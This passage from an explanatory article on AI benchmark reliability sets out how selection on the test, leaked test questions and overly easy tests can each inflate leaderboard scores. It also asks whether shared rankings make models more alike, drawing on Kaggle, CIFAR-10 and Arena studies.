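Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual problems, so others cannot recalculate scores using only the sound ones. Companies have also begun to report results on their own private tests. Keeping questions private makes leaks less likely, but outsiders can't check whether the marking is fair or how many variants the company tried.

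### Telling the causes apart

A high score can lose its meaning because models were selected on the test, because their training data included test questions, or because the test has become too easy. Faulty marking, as in the two coding benchmarks, can make each of these causes harder to recognise. New questions of the same kind and difficulty help to tell them apart.

| Cause | Expected result on new questions | What helps |
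|---|---|---|
| Selection on the test | Scores fall most for models picked from many attempts or tuned on the results | A larger test, less feedback, a final test used once |
| Test questions in the training data | Scores fall for models that saw the questions, even if the developer tried only one model | Questions written after training, or kept private |
| Test too easy | Scores stay high, and good models remain hard to tell apart | Harder questions |

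The new image tests and the Kaggle contests mainly address selection, and they showed little damage from it. They do not show that scores are safe from leaked questions, which can appear in the public text and code used to train language models. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan in which models did much better on coding questions that closely resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least. Familiar questions may also be easier, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

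Lucky selection alone can't explain the 57-point rise in the best score on SWE-Bench Pro. If 1,000 models each had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score among them on the test's 731 problems would be expected to be about five points too high. Better models, adaptive tuning, leaked solutions and lenient tests may also have contributed, but the published scores don't show how much each added.

### Whether shared tests make models alike

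The similarity that Mania and colleagues found among classifiers may not come from the shared test. Researchers also reuse one another's designs, software and training images, which could make their models just as similar without any common ranking. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among models from automated searches on CIFAR-10, where a single team's choice of search method and training data may be enough to explain it.

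Blum and Hardt saw that the top 50 entries in the Kaggle photo contest tended to fail on the same questions, and Roelofs and colleagues suspect that many Kaggle contestants used the same standard software. These studies also lack a comparison with models from teams that had no shared ranking.

Agreement also rises with accuracy. Two models with independent mistakes agree on 68% of the questions if both are 80% accurate, and on 90.5% if both are 95% accurate. A researcher who found that models had grown more alike over the years would have to subtract this effect before attributing the change to the test.

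The Arena experiment suggests one way a shared test could reduce variety among language models. If many companies train on the same voters' prompts and preferences, their models may learn the same style of answer. Singh and colleagues measured how much such training raises a score but did not test whether it makes different companies' models more similar, so this effect is plausible but unproven.
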